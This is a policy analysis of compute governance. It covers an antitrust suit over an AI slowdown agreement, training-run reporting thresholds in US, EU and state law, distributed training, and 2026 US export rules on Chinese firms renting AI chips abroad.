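On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The suit relies on the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements.

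The most important of these date from 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

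The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Public support for a slowdown is not necessarily an agreement, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove one existed.

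Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had already secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies at one stage of negotiations over the annual defence bill. The Trump administration has been hostile to the idea. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and freedom to agree on limits. The administration later called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Critics of corporate power also objected, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

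Antitrust specialists mostly prefer guidance to an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, surveyed unnamed experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The most common answer was that existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation but that advice from the agencies would help. One contributor warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the lawyer Evan Miller, also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

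Safety is a poor defence for an agreement that restricts competition. Another of the Chamber's contributors cited *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers had banned competitive bidding because they feared that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is unsafe.

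Sharing customer records leaves every provider free to sell as much computing as it likes, whereas an agreement to slow down directly limits what customers can buy. That difference would disappear if cloud companies used their shared records to agree on a maximum amount of computing for each developer, or to refuse a customer together. One provider could safely tell another that a customer had failed an identity check if each then decided independently whether to serve that customer. If a government wanted every provider to refuse the customer, it would have to issue the order itself.

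### Where the comparison with banking fails

Cloud examiners would have far fewer companies to supervise than bank examiners do, so they could visit each one much more often. But bank regulators have more power, because a bank needs a licence and, in practice, deposit insurance, and it can lose both. An American cloud company needs neither, so Congress would have to create a comparable threat before cloud examiners' advice carried the same weight.

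The transactions also differ in size. Banks look for suspicious payments of $5,000 among billions of ordinary ones, so they file millions of reports, most of which investigators ignore. Renting the compute for a 10^26 FLOP training run costs $188 million, nearly 38,000 times as much. A cloud regulator might receive a few hundred reports a year and could have someone read every one. But it could tolerate far fewer mistakes, because a single missed frontier run may be the only one that mattered, while a missed $5,000 payment does little damage.

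Bank records reveal more than cloud bills do about the activity investigators care about. A payment record shows who sent money to whom, when and how much, and a transfer between two banks leaves a record at each, so investigators can trace the money from one bank to the next. But if a developer uses two clouds, neither bill has to show the use of the other cloud, and neither shows what the developer computed.

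Banks can also sometimes help recover stolen money. In the 2025 fiscal year, victims of online fraud and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to FinCEN's rapid-response programme. Its partners froze half of that money and returned $95.5 million to the victims. A cloud company can close a developer's account after a training run, but it cannot recover a model the developer has already copied elsewhere. Identity checks on cloud customers therefore have to work before the run ends, while a bank's report can still be useful months after the payment.

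## Reporting large training runs

A government can act on a training run before it ends only if somebody reports the run in time. A cloud provider could report it because it knows how much compute each customer uses, and a developer could because it knows what it is training. Reporting by providers depends on every company with enough chips for a large run, while reporting by developers depends on the developers, however many clouds they use.

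### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 combined the two designs. It called for reports from three groups:

- Developers would report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA.
- Owners of computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second would report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.
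- American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, because such a model might help with cyberattacks.

The Commerce Department included cloud companies' duty to report large training runs in its January 2024 draft rule on identity checks. That September, it proposed rules for developers and cluster owners (Federal Register, 2024). These companies would notify the department every quarter of any large runs and clusters they planned for the next six months. The department would reply with questions about security, safety test results and ownership of the model's weights, and the company would have thirty days to answer.

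The government would have heard about most, but not all, runs before they began. Suppose a developer decided on 20 April to start a ninety-day run on 1 May. Its next notice would be due on 15 July, and its answers to the department's questions might not arrive until mid-August, after the run had ended. Larger data centers make this problem worse because they shorten runs. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. At that speed, a 10^26 FLOP run takes about six days, so a company could plan and finish one between two quarterly notices.

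The department estimated that no more than fifteen companies exceeded its thresholds and that the reports would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. It had estimated that the identity checks would apply to as many as 1,837 companies. Reports from developers and cluster owners would therefore have been a much smaller undertaking than checks by every cloud company.

The cluster threshold, a peak of 10^20 operations a second, was higher than a 10^26 FLOP run requires. Reaching it takes about 101,000 H100s, while 43,000 are enough to complete such a run in ninety days. A cloud company with 43,000 H100s could therefore have hosted the run without owning a reportable cluster. If the customer was American, neither draft would have required the cloud company to report the run, and the government would have had to rely on the developer's own report.

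Both drafts were unfinished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The department had collected some of the information a year earlier through a mandatory survey of developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Congress had never passed a law specifically requiring AI developers to report, so the president could end the programme alone.

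### What Europe, California and New York require

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, and puts the duty on the developer. The Act calls the developer a "provider", but it does not mean a cloud company. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will. It must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough.

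California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting compute used for later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers of covered models must publish information about each new one when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state within fifteen days. A violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which is similar, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

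Neither California's nor New York's law requires a developer to announce a training run before it starts, so the two states would mostly learn about a model when the developer released it or when something went wrong. Of the three laws, only the EU's includes training-run reporting in the strict sense.

### The federal bills of late 2026

Congress has not replaced the revoked order. Committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more ambitious proposals that were under consideration by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

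| Proposal | Sponsor | Who tests the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and limits on the pace of development |

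The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, with duties that grew with the developer's size. The revised version and the other two proposals would all leave stronger state laws in place, including California's and New York's.

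All three proposals regulate developers, and Hashim and colleagues mention no reporting duty for cloud companies in any of them. But the SAFE draft would let the government set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Compute is the most obvious input, and a limit on it would do little unless somebody could measure a developer's total use across all its cloud providers. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the draft, including any such limit, would take effect only after eighteen months.

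### Which duties depend on the number of clouds

| Duty | Who reports | Does the number of clouds matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Report foreign customers' runs (2023 order) | Cloud company | Yes, because every capable provider has to comply |
| Report large clusters (2023 order) | Cluster owner | Yes, but only owners of about 100,000 H100s or more count |
| Give notice of a large run (2023 order, EU) | Developer | Only when the government checks the report |
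| Publish a safety framework and report incidents (California, New York) | Developer | No |
| Stay within limits on compute (SAFE draft) | Developer | Only when the government checks the report |

Making developers report their own computing has a large advantage when they rent from several cloud providers. A developer's ordinary bookkeeping covers what it rents from all of them, so an inspector can add up the total from its accounts. The inspector doesn't have to ask the providers to combine their records, which is awkward for companies that compete with each other.

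The inspector still has to know that the developer's accounts are accurate. Financial auditors check a company's cash by writing to its banks to confirm the balances. An AI inspector could likewise ask each cloud provider in the accounts to confirm how many chip-hours it had sold to the developer. That would catch a developer that understated its use of a listed provider, but not one that left a provider out altogether. To find an omitted provider, the government would have to ask every cloud provider, so the work would grow with the number of providers. But even a hundred would be few compared with the nearly 14,000 institutions that FinCEN asks about suspects.

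Provider records have a more serious limitation for the largest developers. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the third quarter of 2026 at almost $10 billion. That would pay for about 53 runs of 10^26 FLOP at $188 million each. Most of the money presumably went on experiments and on running models for customers, but nobody could tell from the bills. A bill can rule out a frontier run by an unknown customer with a few thousand chips, but it rules out almost nothing for Anthropic.

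To check a claim about a single run, the government would therefore need records of what the chips were doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each developer log every job's chip-hours, purpose and model, and the person who started it. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version. With stronger audits, they think the error could fall to about 6%. That would be accurate enough for the method's intended use, which is to check how a company divides its computing between research and customers. But 6% of Anthropic's quarterly spending is $600 million, enough for three runs of 10^26 FLOP, so the method would not establish whether a particular run had taken place.

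Some of this information is already public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic published these figures voluntarily and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. Voluntary reporting is useful as long as a company wants to be believed, but it does not protect against a developer that prefers not to report or that nobody has heard of.

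Epoch AI found that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, which leaves plenty of chips for developers the government has not yet identified. The leading developers' own reports, however accurate, do not cover the rest of that compute. Cloud providers are the obvious source of information about who uses it, so a government that relied only on reports from developers would still want providers to identify new developers.

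### Training across many sites

Developers no longer have to train a model in one building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two practices that policy debates often confuse. In *distributed* training, one organisation coordinates several distant data centres. In *decentralised* training, many contributors pool their chips over the internet without a central coordinator.

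Large companies already split training runs across several data centers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google did with Gemini 1.5. They do this mainly because the largest runs need well over 100 megawatts of electricity, and few places can quickly supply much more than that. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but predicts that companies will first build single sites of several gigawatts.

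Sites with slow connections can train a model together by exchanging updates only occasionally. Each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data for many steps. The sites then exchange their changes, average them and start again from the result. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that sites using a method called DiLoCo could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with little loss of quality.

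In the earlier estimate for a trillion-parameter model trained over a link between two clouds, exchanging updates every 500 steps instead of after every step would cut the transfer time from 185 days to about nine hours. However, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which makes training less effective. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one copy to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third. A large company might well accept that loss to get access to more power. The speed of the connection is therefore a weak safeguard against a run that spans two clouds.

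A company that trains openly across its own sites poses little difficulty for oversight, because the sites are large and the company knows the total compute used. However, the training could fall outside a rule about clusters. The 2024 draft counted machines as one cluster only if a data-center network faster than 300 gigabits a second connected them, so distant sites with slower links would have counted separately. The rule about training runs would still have applied, which is a good reason to have both rules.

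Decentralised runs are much smaller. The largest published run using DiLoCo's approach is Covenant-72B, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The table compares it with the legal thresholds and with Epoch AI's estimates for well-known models, including its figure for Grok 4, the largest run it lists.

| Run or threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
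|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 21 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 44 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 140 |
| California and New York threshold | 10^26 | 210 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 |

Epoch AI found that the compute of the largest decentralised training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held, but Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely to happen this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to assemble enough chips. The largest network it found in late 2025 would have needed three and a half years to complete 10^26 operations.

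Decentralized training can reach a fixed compute threshold more easily than it can catch up with a moving frontier. If training compute grew twentyfold a year, a successor to Covenant-72B would pass the EU threshold after about one year and California's after less than two. Governments would then have to decide who must report a model that hundreds of people trained together. Today's projects usually have a company behind them, such as Prime Intellect or Nous Research, and they announce their runs to attract contributors, so the responsible company is easy to find. If a network had no coordinator, no cloud provider would see the whole run and there would be no obvious developer to report it, so neither provider reporting nor developer reporting would work.

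Another danger is that a developer could secretly split one run among several clouds, and here the number of providers matters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting a large cash deposit to stay below a bank's reporting limit. Kryś and colleagues think providers might notice such a run from how much data leaves each cluster and the addresses it goes to, but that this will be hard unless providers share information. Rahman concludes from a simulation that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing threshold with scattered hardware, at steeply rising cost. The simulation extrapolates far beyond the small experiments it is based on, so it is better evidence that thresholds need some backup than that anyone could hide a frontier run today.

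### Frontier models below the threshold

Even with a single, perfectly honest cloud provider, reporting based on training compute could miss models that advance the frontier of AI capabilities. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them considerably less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. The figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong (backslashN, 2026).

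The statement covers most of the models, but a reply to that post points out that Anthropic's largest ones may have used more. Anthropic is probably not the only developer with models below 10^26. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, is also below that level.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would therefore leave out some of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said it already had, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). For example, he said regulation did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, because the rules relied on this threshold. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected it to accelerate as AI does more of the research.

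Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish thinks this threshold would burden Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. An argument against one's own commercial interest deserves some credit, although a company as large as Anthropic can easily afford the paperwork.

How a lower threshold affects the cloud market depends on who has to report. The number of cloud providers matters a great deal if providers must report, but not if large developers do. A 10^25 FLOP run takes about 4,300 H100s for ninety days. Those chips would cost roughly $130 million to buy, compared with $1.3 billion at the higher threshold. Many neoclouds could own that many chips, and each would need a way to recognise reportable runs. The case for putting the main reporting duty on developers therefore gets stronger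 as training becomes more efficient.

A new threshold would also become outdated quickly. Rahman uses an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, after about two years developers need a tenth of the compute for the same result, so a threshold meant to cover models of a given ability would have to keep falling.

Meanwhile, the largest developers keep buying more chips, which increases the number of models above a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator that wanted a manageable list would have to raise the threshold. The paper also considers a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This would cover only 14 to 16 models a year in the median forecast.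 With Grok 4 as the largest run, however, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP and could miss a very efficient model from Anthropic.

No single threshold can both keep the list short and catch every dangerous model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) anticipated this and recommended using compute only as a first filter, to identify models for closer testing. The filter has worked less well than its supporters hoped, but it still takes little effort to apply, and a developer can use it before the model exists, unlike a test of what the model can do.

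AI companies are discussing other measures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that each company adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would cross a limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit. For example, it leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Cloud providers would also find a limit based on loss harder to check, because they can count chip-hours but can't measure a model's loss without access to the model.

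Cloud records could still trigger a report if the law counted a customer's total computing instead of its largest run, as Egan and Heim's identity checks would. Anthropic's quarterly spending would put it above any plausible threshold, even if all its models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. A total would not identify the dangerous model, and many large customers only run finished models for their users. But the government could use totals to decide which companies to question, and a developer would find it much harder to reduce its total than to train one model more efficiently.

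## Chinese companies renting chips abroad and the US rule of November 2026

Chinese AI developers rent large numbers of American chips in Southeast Asia, from companies ranging from little-known neoclouds to large data-center operators. Until November 2026, American export law put few limits on these rentals. A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, now requires data centers worldwide to check who owns their customers and to get a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese ones. This is the closest case to a real test of oversight across many compute providers.

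### The gap in the export rules

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands, but a customer in Shanghai who rents a chip in Malaysia never receives it. In January 2009, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. A foreign data center could therefore rent chips to companies that would have needed a licence to buy them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

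Chinese developers had good reason to rent chips abroad. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that leading chips from the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon perform 55% to 75% below Nvidia's H100. She cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips rented abroad supply 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and could supply 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of the overseas rental is in Southeast Asia, so that region would supply roughly 15% of China's computing power in 2026.

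The Biden administration tried to control the spread of advanced chips with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and adopted the remote-access controls eighteen months later.

### Megaspeed's contract with Alibaba

Megaspeed International, a Singapore neocloud spun off from a Chinese gaming company, has reportedly made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). At an assumed $30,000 each, $12 billion would buy up to 400,000 H100s, although some of the money would go on servers and networking.

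The best-documented rental is Megaspeed's contract with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Stanciuc (2026) reports the contract's dates in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, based on corporate and customs records that Bloomberg obtained. The dates of the American investigation come from ChinaTechNews's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

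| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Apex signs a service agreement with Megaspeed |
| 18 June 2024 | Apex pays Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance |
| Within a week of the payment | Megaspeed starts importing Nvidia chips |
| During 2024 | US authorities start investigating Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Commerce officials ask Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its list of companies it will not sell to |
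| 23 November 2026 | The Commerce Department blacklists Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies |

A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment was a deposit on rented computing power. Neoclouds commonly want a guaranteed customer before they buy chips. At $2 an hour per chip, $474 million would rent 237 million H100-hours, about two and a half times what a 10^26 FLOP training run needs. A small provider can therefore serve a frontier-scale customer if the customer pays enough in advance.

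Renting computing power to Alibaba was apparently legal in 2024. The investigation is about who really owns Megaspeed and whether it smuggled chips into China. Ownership matters because the United States already required a licence to sell advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the chips were going. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba says Apex "has never diverted" restricted chips and that it will challenge the blacklisting.

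The Commerce Department said there was a significant risk that the seven companies were diverting chips or would divert them. It is unclear what findings led the department to list Apex. The department can list a company because of a risk, so the listing is not proof that anyone broke the law.

The authorities blacklisted Megaspeed about seventeen months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. A customer with enough chips could have completed five ninety-day training runs in that time. American officials had already noticed Megaspeed among hundreds of providers, and had inspected the company and interviewed a senior executive around June 2025.

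Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later blamed the Commerce Department for the delay, while President Trump said the commerce secretary had been careful not to upset China. As with TD Bank, officials knew about the problem long before they did much about it, and a more concentrated cloud market would not have made the decision to act easier.

### Other providers

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, is probably a much larger tenant in Southeast Asia than Alibaba. Garcia Herrero reports that two China-linked operators, Bridge and DayOne, have 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest data-center companies, and that their ties to China are mainly through ByteDance. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion, or 64%, of a loan of almost $30 billion to ByteDance, reportedly for data centers in the region.

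Nobody publishes a list of who uses these data centers. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of the working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, but the figure would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. The users of a large part of the market are therefore unknown, a problem that KYC duties are supposed to solve.

Chinese users have also gained access to restricted chips through hyperscalers. In 2024 Reuters found public tender documents showing that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought access to Nvidia chips on Amazon Web Services (AWS) through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University spent about $28,000, which would buy 14,000 H100-hours at $2 each. AWS said it complied with American law.

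These purchases were tiny compared with Megaspeed's contract, so the known cases suggest that smaller operators handled the largest rentals. Because the rentals were generally legal, this may reflect those operators' willingness to take Chinese customers more than weak checks. The AWS purchases show that a resale chain can also hide the final user from a very large provider.

### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

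In January 2026 the United States made it easier to sell some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, directly to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security had normally refused applications to export these chips there, but under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) it now considers each application on its merits.

The exporter must meet several conditions. It must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips, and an independent American laboratory must test the shipment. The total computing power of a given chip sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received. Some conditions also cover people who will use the chips remotely:

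- The buyer must have KYC procedures that keep out prohibited users, such as foreign armed forces and intelligence services, and the exporter must send the bureau a description of them.
- The exporter must list any intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or whose parent company is based there.
- A buyer that rents out the chips may not transfer the weights of a model trained on them to a user it has not disclosed, unless the bureau agrees.

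The restriction on model weights goes further than the identity checks in the Commerce Department's 2024 draft. It applies to the result of the computation, because a military user could benefit from a model without renting a chip.

But the remote user identifies itself to the buyer in China, who passes the details to the exporter, who passes them to the bureau. The bureau says it will routinely confirm the certifications, but American officials cannot visit a Chinese data center as easily as a bank examiner can visit a bank. The bureau expected the rule to add about 100 licence applications a year, which is few enough to read closely, but close reading will not expose a false list of users if everyone in the chain repeats it.

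### How the November 2026 rule works

The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers chip rentals outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to ship or transfer chips when someone knows that the chips will provide a lot of computing power to certain foreign customers. The rule does not make renting itself an export, and Wiley therefore describes the agency's old position on cloud computing as narrower but not entirely gone.

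Suppose a Malaysian cloud company with no American parent orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent half of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer. The rule would apply as follows:

1. The chips need a licence to enter Malaysia, whoever the customers are. The same is true of Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which the Commerce Department considers unusually likely places for chips to go astray.
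2. The Malaysian company has to look beyond the Singapore subsidiary to its ultimate parent. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Checks on customers must include direct and indirect ownership or control.
3. The company compares the rented computing power with a limit of 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of computing power. A thousand H100s come to about 15.8 million, so the rental needs a licence.
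4. Dividing the chips between two sites doesn't help if the sites work as one system. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers count together when their network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
5. If the company first rents the chips to a Japanese bank and later offers them to the Chinese developer, it needs a licence when the use changes. This applies even to a company that bought the chips second-hand.

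The duty depends on what the supplier or data center operator "knows". In American export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. But a provider that asks sensible questions and gets convincing but false answers may not have the knowledge that triggers the duty.

The November rule combines sites based on what they do together, so sites with a slow connection could still count as one. This suits modern training better than the test of connection speed in the Commerce Department's 2024 draft on cluster reporting. But a provider can most easily apply the November rule's test to its own sites. If unrelated companies rent to the same developer, each may know only about its own part.

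Data centers that were already supplying more than the limit to Chinese companies have ninety days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". This threat mainly affects the provider's future chip purchases, so it is stronger against companies that have to keep buying newer chips to attract customers than against those that expect to earn most of their money from the chips they already have.

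### The exception for recommendation systems

The remote-access licence does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose products and videos for each user. The bureau considers them less of a threat to national security.

This exception makes the provider's job much harder. ByteDance could use one group of chips to recommend videos and another to train a chatbot, and it could move chips between the two. The provider cannot see the customer's code or data, so it would have to infer what each group is doing from power use and network traffic, and such inferences are not fully reliable.

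A provider could ask ByteDance to keep its recommendation systems on separate machines and let an auditor inspect them. Otherwise, the provider would largely have to accept ByteDance's description of what it was running. Confirming ByteDance's identity would be easier. The exception is therefore the part of the November rule most like the verification that safety proposals would require from compute providers.

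### How many chips the limit allows

A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. A total of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore about 758 H100s.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Number of chips at the limit |
|---|---|---|
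| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| A chip at the January rule's upper limit | 21,000 | 571 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 |

At $30,000 each, 758 H100s would cost about $23 million and draw roughly one megawatt. Garcia Herrero concludes that the limit is low enough to affect almost any AI data center. It would certainly affect many more companies than a rule that covered only frontier training.

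In ninety days, 758 H100s running at 30% of their peak speed would perform about 1.8 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a fifth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and the chips would need about fourteen years to reach 10^26. The low limit makes more sense given that the bureau aims to stop rivals from running advanced models as well as training them. A military or intelligence service can do a lot with a finished model running on a few hundred chips.

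The low limit also makes it impractical to assemble a frontier training run from small rentals. A customer would need about 57 separate data centers, each just below the limit, to get the 43,000 H100s needed for a ninety-day run of 10^26 FLOP. If the sites trained one model together, they might well count as linked.

TPP measures how much computing power a customer can use at one time, not how much it uses in total. A customer that rented 700 H100s for four years would stay below the limit and still perform more operations than the estimate for GPT-4's training. The model would probably be far behind the frontier by then, so the loophole matters little for a race between countries. It could matter more for a safety rule if old methods were enough to produce a dangerous model. Heim and colleagues suggest tracking both speed and total use, which would cover both cases.

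### Checking nationality instead of safety

The bureau wants to prevent companies from countries such as China from training and running advanced models on American chips. It does not require safety tests or notice of large training runs. Under the rule, an American developer that took no safety precautions could rent any number of chips, while a Chinese company would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s for weather forecasting.

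A provider can often establish a customer's nationality from company registers and ownership documents, but it usually lacks the information needed to decide whether a training run is dangerous. If the November rule works, it will be good evidence that many providers can identify and turn away one kind of customer, though not that they can judge what customers do with the chips.

In another respect, the rule is a harder test than a safety rule would be. Garcia Herrero estimates that more than 45% of data-center capacity in Malaysia and Thailand is linked to China, so some providers could lose a large part of their business under strict enforcement. A safety rule for frontier training would affect only a few customers, and most of them would probably comply instead of leaving, so providers would have less to gain from ignoring violations. If Southeast Asian companies evade the November rule,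 that would not show that cloud companies elsewhere would ignore a rule about dangerous models.

The licensing system also creates some odd incentives because the bureau's policy varies with how a Chinese company gets access to the same chip.

| What the Chinese company wants | Licensing policy |
|---|---|
| To buy H200s for a data center in China | Case by case, with the January conditions |
| To buy H200s for its own data center in another country | The bureau normally refuses |
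| To rent more than 12,000,000 TPP from a foreign data center | Case by case |
| To rent less than that | No remote-access licence, though the chips may need a licence to enter the country |

A Chinese company might therefore find it easier to buy H200s for use at home than to put them in its own data center in Malaysia. The limit on total exports to China may justify this on military grounds, but it looks backwards for oversight, because American officials have a better chance of inspecting chips in Southeast Asia than in China.

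### The exemption for American companies

Under the November rule, chips can go to the five high-risk countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) without the new country licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. This exemption comes with a reporting duty. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the American companies file the reports monthly, but Morrison Foerster assigns the duty to whoever exports or transfers the chips.

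The exemption does not cover Chinese customers. Microsoft could import chips for a data center in Johor, Malaysia's main data-center region, without the country licence, but it would need a remote-access licence to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to ByteDance.

The bureau's summary of the rule does not explain the exemption, but several reasons are likely. American courts and investigators can more easily obtain documents from a company headquartered in the United States, and can punish its executives. An American parent also removes one possible route for diversion, through a local company with a hidden owner in China. If every hyperscaler needed a licence for each shipment, the bureau would have less time for doubtful buyers. The administration also wants the world to adopt American technology, an aim it repeats in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access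 to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The most immediate effect on competition is delay. Suppose a Malaysian provider and an American hyperscaler each order 8,700 H100s, roughly the number needed to complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in ninety days. If the Malaysian provider waits ninety days for its licence, it misses about $38 million in rent at $2 an hour, or 14% of what the chips cost, while the hyperscaler can start earning immediately. The Malaysian provider also can't promise its customers a date, and its bank can't be sure the chips will arrive at all.

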